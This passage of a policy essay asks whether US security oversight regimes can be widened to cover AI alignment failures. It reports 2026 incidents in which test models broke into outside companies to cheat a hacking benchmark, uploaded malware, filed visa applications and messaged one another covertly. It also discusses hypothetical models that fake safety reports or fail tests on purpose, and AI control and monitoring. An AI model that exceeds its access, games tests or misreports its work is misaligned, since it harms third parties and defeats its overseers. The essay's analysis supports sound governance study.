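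The regulations also required each registered laboratory to write a biosafety plan suited to its agents and to train its staff. Inspectors used checklists based partly on a standard safety manual and on NIH's guidelines for genetic research, which the DNA committee had first written. The programme could suspend or revoke the registration of a laboratory that broke the rules, and did so ten times between 2003 and 2016. On the five degrees of coverage, biosafety had reached a binding duty, and the programme could stop work at a laboratory that neglected it. Supporters of the foothold thesis can fairly claim this as a success, because Congress had created the programme in response to terrorism.

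Inspectors spent much of their time guarding against theft. Both laboratory staff and a group of experts convened by GAO complained about the hours spent counting vials and comparing them with the records. Some inspectors checked that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. The experts doubted that the counting even prevented theft, since a thief could take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the count. No laboratory had reported a theft since 2003. Meanwhile, a Defense Department laboratory had accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. Nobody fell ill, but the department did not discover the error until May 2015.

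Senior officials in the Agriculture Department's half of the programme defended the emphasis on security to GAO. They said that they had a mandate to focus on it, and that they might lose sight of the programme's original goals if they moved too far towards safety. They also said that an inspector can easily see whether a door has a lock, but has more trouble telling whether researchers are handling germs safely. Their reasons are very close to what Biber's theory of agencies with several goals predicts, and a cyber reviewer with a new duty to study deception could give the same ones.

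The programme did respond to accidents, however. New regulations in January 2017 required laboratories to confirm that their methods for killing germs before sharing them worked. Ineffective methods had led to the anthrax shipments, and GAO had examined the problem in a 2016 report. The rules came 20 months after the Defense Department discovered the shipments and did not need a new statute. The health department's half of the programme, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs, also tracked how many laboratory workers caught infections, and its mission statement included safety alongside security.

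This probably happened partly because the CDC is a health agency, whose staff already knew how people catch diseases at work. It probably also helped that inspectors were already in the laboratories, examining pathogens that are dangerous whether or not anybody wants to misuse them. AI reviewers would have this second advantage when examining a model that passes the cyber threshold. But most of the agencies that lead the AI review specialise in security, so a closer comparison would be laboratory oversight run by the FBI.

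### Germs that were not on the list

The safety duties applied only to laboratories that worked with listed agents, and officials had chosen the list largely with attackers in mind. A laboratory that needed strict containment for an unlisted germ, such as West Nile virus in 2017, could be outside the programme. So could a scientist who altered an unlisted virus so that it spread more easily, though NIH's guidelines might still have applied. The cyber threshold for AI models works like this list and would leave out Model C.

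Laboratory oversight in Britain and Canada began with accidents instead. British safety inspectors started overseeing laboratories after a smallpox outbreak in 1978. Canada created its public health agency partly because of the 2003 SARS outbreak, when officials could not find out which laboratories held samples of the virus. Both countries regulate all potentially hazardous germs, which in Canada means thousands, and add security rules for a small number that terrorists might want. In Britain, a counterterrorism office handles the security rules and sometimes inspects laboratories with the safety regulator.

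Officials from both countries told GAO that dealing with safety also takes care of many security problems. If they are right, it matters whether oversight is set up first for safety or for security. Good containment makes a germ harder to steal as well as less likely to escape, but locks and background checks don't fix a faulty method for killing anthrax. The AI equivalent of putting safety first would be to start with oversight of models that act beyond their permissions, then add special rules for those that are good at hacking. The United States has instead started with models that are good at hacking.

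GAO compared only two countries with the United States, though, and picked Britain and Canada partly because their oversight differed from the American kind. It also relied mostly on what officials there said about their own systems, so its findings can't show that British laboratories have fewer accidents.

### New enemies and old accidents

These cases suggest that security charters expand easily to cover new threats from adversaries but only with difficulty to cover accidents or design faults, though this pattern is less consistent than it first appears.

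| Programme | New threats from adversaries | Accidents and design faults |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment | Widened in 1988, 2007 and 2018 | Outside its statute |
| NSA and civilian computers | Widened in 1984, narrowed in 1987, partly restored in 1989 | No attempt |
| Chemical plants | Exemption for water plants still in place in 2014 | House bill failed in the Senate |
| Select agents | Widened in 2001 and 2002 | Safety duties, but only for listed agents |

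Only foreign investment review and the select agent programme clearly widened to meet new hostile threats. Congress cut back the NSA's authority. It also left water and wastewater plants out of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), even though some of them hold the same dangerous chemicals as the facilities CFATS covered. The EPA and Homeland Security asked for authority over those plants. Water companies objected that an order to close a plant could leave a town without sanitation or water to fight fires.

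Even fewer cases test whether security oversight expands to cover accidents. CFIUS and the NSA had no real opportunity to take on harms without an attacker, which leaves only the chemical and laboratory programmes, and their outcomes differed. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a security programme can take on safety duties, and that legislators can refuse to allow this even when the same change would serve both security and safety.

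Political opposition may explain the results better than the kind of threat does. Foreign buyers have little support in Congress, while chemical companies and water utilities have plants in almost every district. Many of the select agent laboratories belonged to universities or to the government itself, and safety rules slowed their work rather than shutting down a whole line of business. AI developers are more like the chemical companies, since they are large American firms that stand to lose a lot if a rule delays a product. If this explanation is right, reviewers could add alignment tests fairly easily as long as nothing depended on the results, but would meet serious resistance once a bad result could delay a release.

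Secrecy is another obstacle that comes with a security charter. CFATS treated plants' weaknesses and security plans as protected information, and emergency workers and neighbours complained that this made it harder to prepare for a disaster. The select agent programme did not tell laboratories who else worked with the same germs or give details of others' violations. Some laboratory staff told GAO they wanted to hear more about one another's accidents. Secrecy helps stop thieves from using the information, but it also keeps people from learning from each other's mistakes. AI developers would have the same problem if government testers found a new kind of deception in one company's model and the results were classified.

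## Can a cyber mandate be stretched to alignment under existing law?

Congress barred officials by statute from requiring chemical plants to use safer chemicals. The AI cyber review rests only on an executive order, so a president can easily widen it, but it is hard to enforce.

### What an order can do alone

A president can direct federal agencies' work within the laws that govern them and the money Congress provides, so Trump could amend Executive Order 14409 to add tests for deception. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has some statutory support for this, because a 2020 law requires its parent agency, NIST, to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Developers could voluntarily submit their models for the new tests, as they already do for the hacking tests. A company that objected could refuse, so it would have little reason to sue.

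The president can require companies to take part, however, only with authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, because neither had given him that power. Just Security points out that the June AI order does not invoke any statute, and argues that the courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme without even an arguable basis in one.

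In October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told AI companies that reporting and fixing incidents was "not optional". Their statement did not make clear how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the companies. Six of them had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), which he calls "morally binding" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that kept quiet about an incident would be breaking a promise, but not necessarily a law. It might still hesitate to do so, because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June.

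An executive order can bind companies if an existing statute authorizes it. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about military supplies, to make developers of the largest models report the results of their safety tests. The order defined the models it covered to include those that could evade human control through "deception or obfuscation". The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 to collect these reports every quarter, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

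This is probably the closest the federal government has come to a binding duty on alignment without a new law. The duty covered only information and did not let anyone stop a release. Critics objected that Congress had not meant the act to be used for overseeing AI. A president who tried again would face the same objection, and the relevant powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

### Tobacco, greenhouse gases and fishing boats

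In 1996 the FDA classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, and restricted their sale and advertising to young people. The wording of the 1938 act seemed to fit, since it covered products intended to affect the functions of the body. But in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. The majority reasoned that the act would require the FDA to ban a drug as dangerous as tobacco, and that Congress plainly did not want a ban, because it had passed six laws since 1965 that regulated cigarettes without banning them. The FDA had also said for decades that it lacked this power. In 2009 Congress passed a law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco but prohibited it from banning cigarettes outright.

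An agency that tried to turn the cyber review into a licensing scheme would face similar arguments, starting with the government's statements that the framework is voluntary. The six tobacco laws also show the risk of narrow legislation. If Congress required hacking tests but left out tests for deception, a judge could later treat the omission as deliberate. This may be the best legal argument for the lock-in thesis, because a narrow AI statute could leave agencies with less room to act than they have now.

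The Supreme Court accepted a broader reading of a statute in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Clean Air Act was written when people worried mainly about smog and soot, and the EPA had told petitioners that it had no authority over greenhouse gases from new cars. Five of the nine justices disagreed, because the act defines an air pollutant very broadly. They saw no conflict with the tobacco case, since limits on car emissions would not lead to a ban on cars. The EPA then had to consider whether greenhouse gases endanger people, and in 2009 it found that they do. Outsiders had to push the reluctant agency to take on the wider job, as they did with the Atomic Energy Commission and warm rivers.

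The Supreme Court limited this sort of reading in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Obama administration's plan for power stations would have cut emissions partly by moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The justices held, by six votes to three, that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. The EPA could still set limits based on what an individual power station could do, but it could not rely on a rarely used clause to reorganise the industry.

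In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding. It now argues that the Clean Air Act never allowed it to regulate cars to address climate change, and it relies partly on the *West Virginia* decision. States and health groups have challenged the repeal in court. The finding had survived three changes of president and a Supreme Court willing to hear the original argument, but officials withdrew it after 16 years.

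In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means. For the previous 40 years, they had accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. They must still respect an agency's choices where Congress has explicitly given it discretion.

Suppose Congress passed a law telling CAISI to control "cyber risks from AI models". Before 2024, a judge might have accepted the centre's argument that a deceptive model is a cyber risk, as long as that was a reasonable reading of the law. A judge would now look for the best reading, which would probably cover unprompted break-ins but not false safety reports. A law covering "any serious risk that the centre identifies" would give the centre far more discretion, but the centre might then have to explain why such a short phrase gave it power over a whole industry.

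Presidents face these limits too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. An order that used the same law to require alignment tests would have a weak legal basis.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could license AI models, because of the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law. They also expect free speech problems, since a court might treat a licence to release a model as a prior restraint on speech. The government would then have to set clear standards, decide promptly, justify each refusal and give companies access to a court. A classified threshold would fit poorly with the requirement for clear standards.

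Alignment tests could be harder to defend in court than tests for help with weapons. If a court decided that a licence restricted the content of speech, the government would have to show a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think preventing AI help with biological weapons would qualify, by analogy with a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even peaceful training for terrorist groups. But they write that the risk of losing control of an AI system "may prove too abstract for certain courts". They wrote this ten months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an incident a government lawyer could now cite. It would help more in defending tests for agents that break into computers than tests for models that lie.

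### How CISA took on disinformation and gave it up

Voluntary work avoids most of these legal problems, but it can still end suddenly. In January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election, the Department of Homeland Security declared election systems critical infrastructure. This let its cybersecurity staff help states protect voting machines and voter records. The following year Congress turned their office into CISA, under a statute about cybersecurity and infrastructure.

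CISA's staff then moved from the machines to what people believed about them. By the 2020 election the agency was running a website, Rumor Control, that corrected false claims about voting. It also forwarded to social media companies election officials' complaints about false posts. In 2021 its director, Jen Easterly, argued that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure". This was conversion, since the agency's mandate stayed the same while "infrastructure" came to include what people think. Each step had a sensible reason, because a false rumour about polling places can keep people from voting as effectively as a broken machine.

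Republicans called the work censorship. Missouri and Louisiana sued several federal agencies for pressing companies to remove posts, and in 2023 an appeals court restricted what CISA and other agencies could say to the companies. The Supreme Court threw out that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown they were entitled to sue. As a result, CISA was under no court order limiting this work when Trump returned to office.

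In early 2025, the new administration put CISA staff who had worked on disinformation on leave and paused the agency's election security work for a review. It also cut funding for a centre that shared warnings about cyberattacks with local election offices. CISA therefore lost some of its original work on election security as well as its newer work on false claims.

CAISI has reason to take the risk of a political reversal seriously, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was already complaining about "censorship" when he renamed it in 2025. Tests of whether a model tells the truth could attract the same charge, particularly if the questions touched on politics. It would be much harder to object to a test of whether an agent stays on the server it was told to check, so officials who want to widen the review without provoking a reversal might start with tests of that kind.

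### What the FTC can reach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broad statute that prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It has already applied this consumer law to cybersecurity, which is another example of conversion. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel company's systems three times and took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC argued that Wyndham's poor security was an unfair practice, and in 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that it had the authority to bring such a case.

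In 2026 the FTC began to use the same power on AI companies. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the commission confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of September, a day after the White House accord. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the inquiry began that summer. On October 14 the commission sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the commission requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

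Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. A design change would be a striking result for a consumer protection case, but the FTC has so far only asked for evidence and has not accused either company of breaking the law.

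The FTC can treat a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. It does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, so this power is well suited to alignment failures. If the developer of the imaginary Model C, which invents safety checks, advertised it as a reliable software tester, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive without asking whether the model "intended" anything, even though the cyber review misses the model.

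A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Selling an agent that repeatedly made payments its users had not authorised could meet this test, especially if the developer kept selling it after learning of the problem. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that some experts think the FTC could also treat break-ins that an agent wasn't instructed to carry out as unfair or deceptive.

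The difficulty is that many of the incidents behind the inquiry involved unreleased models, which had no customers to mislead, and the companies they broke into were not their users. The FTC could argue that people whose data was exposed suffered an unfair harm. It could also compare what the developers told the public about their safeguards with what they did, which may be why it asked for marketing materials.

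The FTC probably couldn't reach other alignment failures. If a model deliberately failed a dangerous-capabilities test inside its developer's laboratory, nobody outside would have bought or lost anything. A model that had the wrong goal but had not yet acted on it would be even further from harming consumers. The FTC would also struggle to call a company deceptive if it had warned customers that its agent sometimes exceeds its instructions. A developer that publishes detailed promises about its safety work gives the commission more to check than one that says very little, which creates an awkward incentive to say less.

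The FTC mostly acts after something has gone wrong, and usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. Its main tool is an order against one company, typically lasting 20 years, with penalties for breaking it. Such an order could require an AI developer to run regular tests for unauthorised actions and let outsiders check the results, but it would have to be specific. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a reasonable data security programme, because it didn't specify what the company had to do. An order to "prevent deceptive behaviour by AI models" would have the same defect until there is an agreed test for such behaviour.

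These orders can also be reversed. In 2024 the FTC imposed one on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A year later, under a new chair, the FTC set the order aside, citing the administration's AI Action Plan as one reason.

### Hacking law without a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, may be hard to apply to AI agents that break into computers. As Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, the CFAA assumes that a human intended the break-in. The Justice Department advises prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, but nobody at OpenAI told its models to enter Hugging Face's systems.

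Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it assumes someone who knew they were breaking in, which is the element missing here. An employee can have that knowledge, and his employer may be liable for what he does at work, but the law does not recognise a model as a person who can know things in this sense. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, considers attributing the intent to the model and rejects this because it would give the model a kind of personhood. It adds that even the act's provisions on careless damage apply only if the access was intentional.

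Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current CFAA. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, disagreed. He thought the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its models would do this, but that no company could say so after the second or third incident.

Kajunju's argument gets stronger the more often agents misbehave. The law scholar Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed, but he says a company might be at risk if it was "substantially certain" a crime would occur and went ahead anyway, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). Model B, another imaginary model, leaves its assigned task in 3% of runs. A company that ran it 200 times would have a better than 99% chance of at least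 one departure. If the company knew this and did nothing to seal off the test, it could hardly claim that the result was unexpected. A defence lawyer would reply that knowing some run will go wrong is different from knowingly entering a particular company's server. Criminal courts usually resolve that kind of doubt in the defendant's favour.

Civil cases look more promising. In an interview for *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison suits a lawsuit better than a prosecution, because American courts generally make the keeper of a wild animal pay for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. A court would still have to decide that an AI agent is similar enough to a wild animal for the same rule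 to apply.

The law is clearer when an agent does what its user wants. In March 2026 a federal court used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to stop Perplexity from letting its browser agent shop on Amazon for customers, according to the lawyer Zefang Wu. In August, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarized an appeals court's view that an agent can't violate hacking law but the person behind it might. These cases have little to do with alignment, since a shopping agent that follows its user's instructions is working as intended.

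Congress could extend the act to the operators of AI agents, as two senators have proposed, but it would still cover only access to computers. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had filed 20 visa applications through a form on the department's public website. Officials said nobody had hacked or compromised their systems, so a stronger hacking law might not have applied. Punishing that kind of conduct would require a law about fraud or about agents acting without permission.

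### What is open without Congress

Existing law leaves the lower degrees of coverage open and makes the upper ones difficult, though not quite impossible.

| Degree of coverage for alignment | Available without Congress? | How officials could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention in guidance | Yes | Rewrite or withdraw the document |
| Defined incident category | Yes | Rewrite or withdraw the document |
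| Routine testing | Yes, if developers agree | Change the order or the agreements; a developer could also refuse |
| Binding duty | Partly, through reporting powers, government contracts or an FTC order against one company | Revoke the order, change the contract terms or set aside the FTC order |
| Power to delay or bar release | Only by borrowing a law meant for something else, such as export controls | Withdraw the letter, as Lutnick did after 18 days |

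Routine testing is the most useful thing the government could add without a new law, because it would produce the evidence that any later duty would need. But it depends on companies continuing to agree to be tested. They have less reason to agree if the findings could end up in an FTC case, so if the government uses both voluntary tests and subpoenas, it may have to promise to keep them separate.

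Government contracts are a fairly dependable way to impose duties on AI developers. An agency can refuse to buy a model that has not passed a deception test, just as NIH made its rules on gene splicing a condition of its grants. A developer that sold only to the public could ignore the condition, but most leading developers want government contracts.

States can also enforce their own consumer protection laws, which a president cannot revoke. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under these laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. The same laws could apply to a company that overstated how well its agents follow instructions. State cases would continue even if the FTC stopped pursuing the issue, unless Congress overrode the state laws.

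## Did US oversight widen after AI agents broke out of tests in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, at least four companies found that AI models under test had reached other organisations' computers. In October, federal agencies published guidance on AI agents that act without instructions and defined new kinds of incident to cover them, neither of which required a new law. This is the most direct test so far of whether oversight set up for cybersecurity widens, because the summer's events were partly alignment failures and two of the agencies that had to respond, the NSA and CISA, were also behind the cyber review.

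### The summer's breakouts

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on July 21. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, which was responsible for much of the activity. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the public models on its site, according to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*.

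The agents also got into four accounts on four other online services, and OpenAI found that models in separate tests had accessed a few more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the other victims included a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, which it had never intended to release.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had accessed the systems of three real organisations, two of which had not noticed, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). One model uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran, according to Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026).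 Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information. It suspended all hacking tests that might reach the public internet.

In September, Google confirmed an older case in which Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without retrieving any information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Irregular, the security firm that ran the test, was also Anthropic's partner in its own tests that went wrong. Meta's case, which involved one outside firm, became public in early August, according to an NPR report cited in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

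Nobody knows how many similar escapes happened over the summer, but Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands. Anthropic's review found about one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and at that rate a thousand escapes would take some 47 million test runs. But Anthropic's incidents happened only because somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake, so the rate is a poor guide to companies that made this mistake more or less often. Two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing, so relying on victims to report escapes would probably miss many cases.

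### Were these alignment failures?

Many reports used the word "rogue", including Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach* (2026). Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to the word. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). He thought the agent had simply cheated.

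Woodward's objection works better against the idea of a hostile AI than against that of a misaligned one. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, and the models broke into another company in pursuit of a high score, which nobody at OpenAI wanted. The technical report treats this as reward hacking, meaning earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check what the models had done on the various networks, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

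Anthropic's case is less clear. Its models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic called this a containment failure but also said the models' conduct fell short of ideal. A more careful agent might have questioned whether its target was real. Still, this is much closer to an honest mistake than what OpenAI's models did, and Google's and Meta's cases also seem to have begun with errors in how people set up the tests. Officials who looked at all four companies could reasonably conclude that bad containment was the most urgent problem.

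### What counts as an SI control incident

The government responded on October 16, when CAISSI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre), the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA issued ten voluntary "key practices" for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents.

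The document by NIST, NSA and CISA defines an SI control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Only measures meant to define the task's scope or "to ensure human oversight" count. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it.

This definition is broad. The policies can be "explicit or implicit", so an incident can count even if the operator never wrote a rule against breaking into Hugging Face. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. No one has to prove the agent's intent, so investigators can avoid arguing about whether it had gone rogue.

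The footnote starts from the existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which mainly concerns threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and computer systems. It calls control incidents and cybersecurity incidents "not coextensive" because the AI is the source of a control incident, while a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face. The agencies' examples outside hacking include unauthorised payments, unauthorised movements of machinery and contacting outsiders without permission.

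That last example would cover the OpenAI model that posted its benchmark results on GitHub. OpenAI disclosed that incident the day before it announced its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The example would probably also cover the Anthropic test model that filed 20 visa applications through a public form, assuming nobody had told it to.

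Applied to a wider range of cases, the two definitions seem to work as follows.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | SI control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal steals a model from its developer | Yes | No |
| Hidden text on a web page directs an agent to leak files | Yes | No, because an adversary gave the instruction |
| An agent breaks into another company without instructions | Yes | Yes |
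| An agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Probably not | Yes |
| The imaginary Model C reports safety checks it never ran | Probably not | Arguable |
| A model deliberately fails a test of dangerous skills | Probably not | Arguable |
| A model has the wrong goal but has not acted on it | No | No |

The "probably not" entries reflect loose wording in the federal definition, which also covers violations of law or of "acceptable use policies" and, read literally, could include an unauthorised payment. The agencies evidently don't read it that way, since they list payments as an example of what falls outside cybersecurity.

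The arguable cases depend on what it means to compromise a measure that ensures human oversight. If a hospital supplier supervises its software tests mainly through Model C's reports, a false report defeats that oversight in practice. A developer could reply that the model bypassed no control and only did its job badly. Deliberately failing a safety test is a stronger case, because people use the test to decide whether to trust the model. But an investigator would first have to show that the model had failed on purpose.

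### Near-misses and telling the government

The agencies also define a control near-miss as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI had at least one near-miss. On June 27, weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents leaving one another messages on an improvised board. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

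Under the October practices, developers should set criteria for near-misses in advance, have a way to halt agents quickly when one occurs, and restrict communication between agents to the intended channels. A company that followed this advice would have had more reason to stop in June, and the messages might have counted as a full control incident. Its staff could still have judged the risk acceptable, because developers set their own criteria. The agencies list severity scores for incidents as an area for future work.

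Under the last three practices, which deal with reporting, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. This could matter a great deal for alignment, because officials who hear only about break-ins have no reason to think about unauthorised payments or messages. But the document sets no penalty for failing to report, and the White House task force that called reporting "not optional" did not make clear how the government would enforce it.

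Other organisations' duties to report hacking vary. Civilian federal agencies must notify CISA of information security incidents, according to its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reports that private operators of critical infrastructure were still waiting for the details of their own reporting rules in late September 2026, more than four years after Congress passed the underlying law. It is therefore not so unusual that AI developers have no general federal duty to report control incidents. The delay also suggests that a binding rule for them could take years, even with a statute.

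Parnes (2026) argued in December, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, that the practices also leave the organisations that agents break into dangerously exposed. The agencies do advise developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, but those channels are of little use to a victim that hasn't noticed the break-in.

### What the Five Eyes had already said about misaligned agents

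Security agencies had mentioned alignment failures in guidance before any of the breakouts became public. On April 30, the NSA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance from Australia's cybersecurity agency and its partners in the other Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). The announcement listed five kinds of risk from AI agents. One of them, "behavior risks", included "goal misalignment, specification gaming, deceptive behavior, and emergent capabilities". Specification gaming, which is close to reward hacking, means satisfying the wording of an objective while defeating its purpose.

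This list comes closer to what alignment researchers worry about than the October definition, which mentions neither goals nor deception. It came out about a month before Trump signed the order that created the cyber review. At least some people in the security agencies therefore already knew about the problem, so ignorance can't explain why the order leaves out alignment.

But the spring guidance addressed organisations that use agents, including defence contractors, rather than the companies that build them. It also treated misbehaviour as a cybersecurity risk. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance on May 1, it listed "emergent behaviors" among the "new cybersecurity risks" of agents and recommended managing them within existing cybersecurity frameworks. This resembles conversion, whereas the October document gave misbehaviour its own category.

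An organisation that treats deception as a cybersecurity risk can assign it to a security team that already has staff and money, whereas a separate category may have neither. But a separate category gives investigators a reason to record incidents that involved no computer intrusion. The October definition is also easier to apply, because an operator can check whether an agent exceeded its limits but can't easily check whether it has a misaligned goal.

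The NSA (2026) moved partway back towards cybersecurity when it announced the October practices. It described control incidents broadly, as significant actions with real-world impacts that are "outside of the user's intent". But its three examples were unsanctioned network activity, moving data to unauthorised systems, and breaking into systems, with no mention of payments or machinery. The release called the document a cybersecurity information sheet and recommended it particularly to network defenders. Wilson's account of agencies would predict roughly this, since the NSA picked out the parts of a new task that resemble its old one.

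### Containment first

Most of the detailed advice is about keeping agents inside their limits. The first practice lists ten technical controls, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, limiting its network connections and building ways to shut it down. Developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Researchers call this general approach AI control. It is meant to limit the damage if a model misbehaves, whether or not anyone can give the model better goals.

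Nine of the ten controls cite existing cybersecurity guidance. The exception is the advice to give agents instructions that clearly state their task's scope and any restrictions. That control is also the closest to alignment, so the agencies seem to have had the least existing guidance to draw on where the problem least resembled ordinary security.

OpenAI's plan after the incident was wider than the ten federal controls. Its technical report lists stronger containment and monitoring, along with changes to how the company trains models and audits their alignment. None of the federal controls calls for a developer to change what its models tend to do.

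The agencies' emphasis on containment is defensible. Most of the summer's incidents involved faulty containment, and a sealed network protects outsiders whatever the model's reason for trying to leave it. Developers can also verify a network restriction today, while researchers haven't settled on how to test for deception. But containment does little to stop Model C from inventing results in the reports it has permission to write.

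The October document does encourage developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators, but who they choose will affect what gets examined. Johnson reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms may be better at tracing how an intruder moved through a network, but less interested in whether the model was reward hacking. Following the critics' advice could therefore improve security audits but leave fewer people examining alignment.

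Monitoring has a similar problem. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies now relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies ask developers to validate their monitors and to test their controls with both people and AI systems. A security team might check whether an outsider could tamper with a monitor, but alignment also requires checking whether the monitor would report another model's misconduct, which depends on the monitor's own tendencies.

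The definition also excludes actions that an adversary instructed. If an attacker plants a hidden instruction in a web page or builds a backdoor into a model, the agencies count what the agent does next as instructed. This keeps ordinary attacks, which existing work already covers, out of the new category. The exclusion is awkward for CAISSI, because the part of its remit closest to studying deception is looking for covert behaviour in foreign models. A backdoored Chinese model would fall under that remit but not under the new definition. An American model that learned to deceive its testers might meet the definition, but it would fall outside that remit.

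Classifying a real incident could also take time. An agent that copies files to an outside server may be following a planted instruction or acting on its own, and the first logs might look the same either way. It would be sensible to report anything that might be a control incident and correct the label once investigators find the cause.

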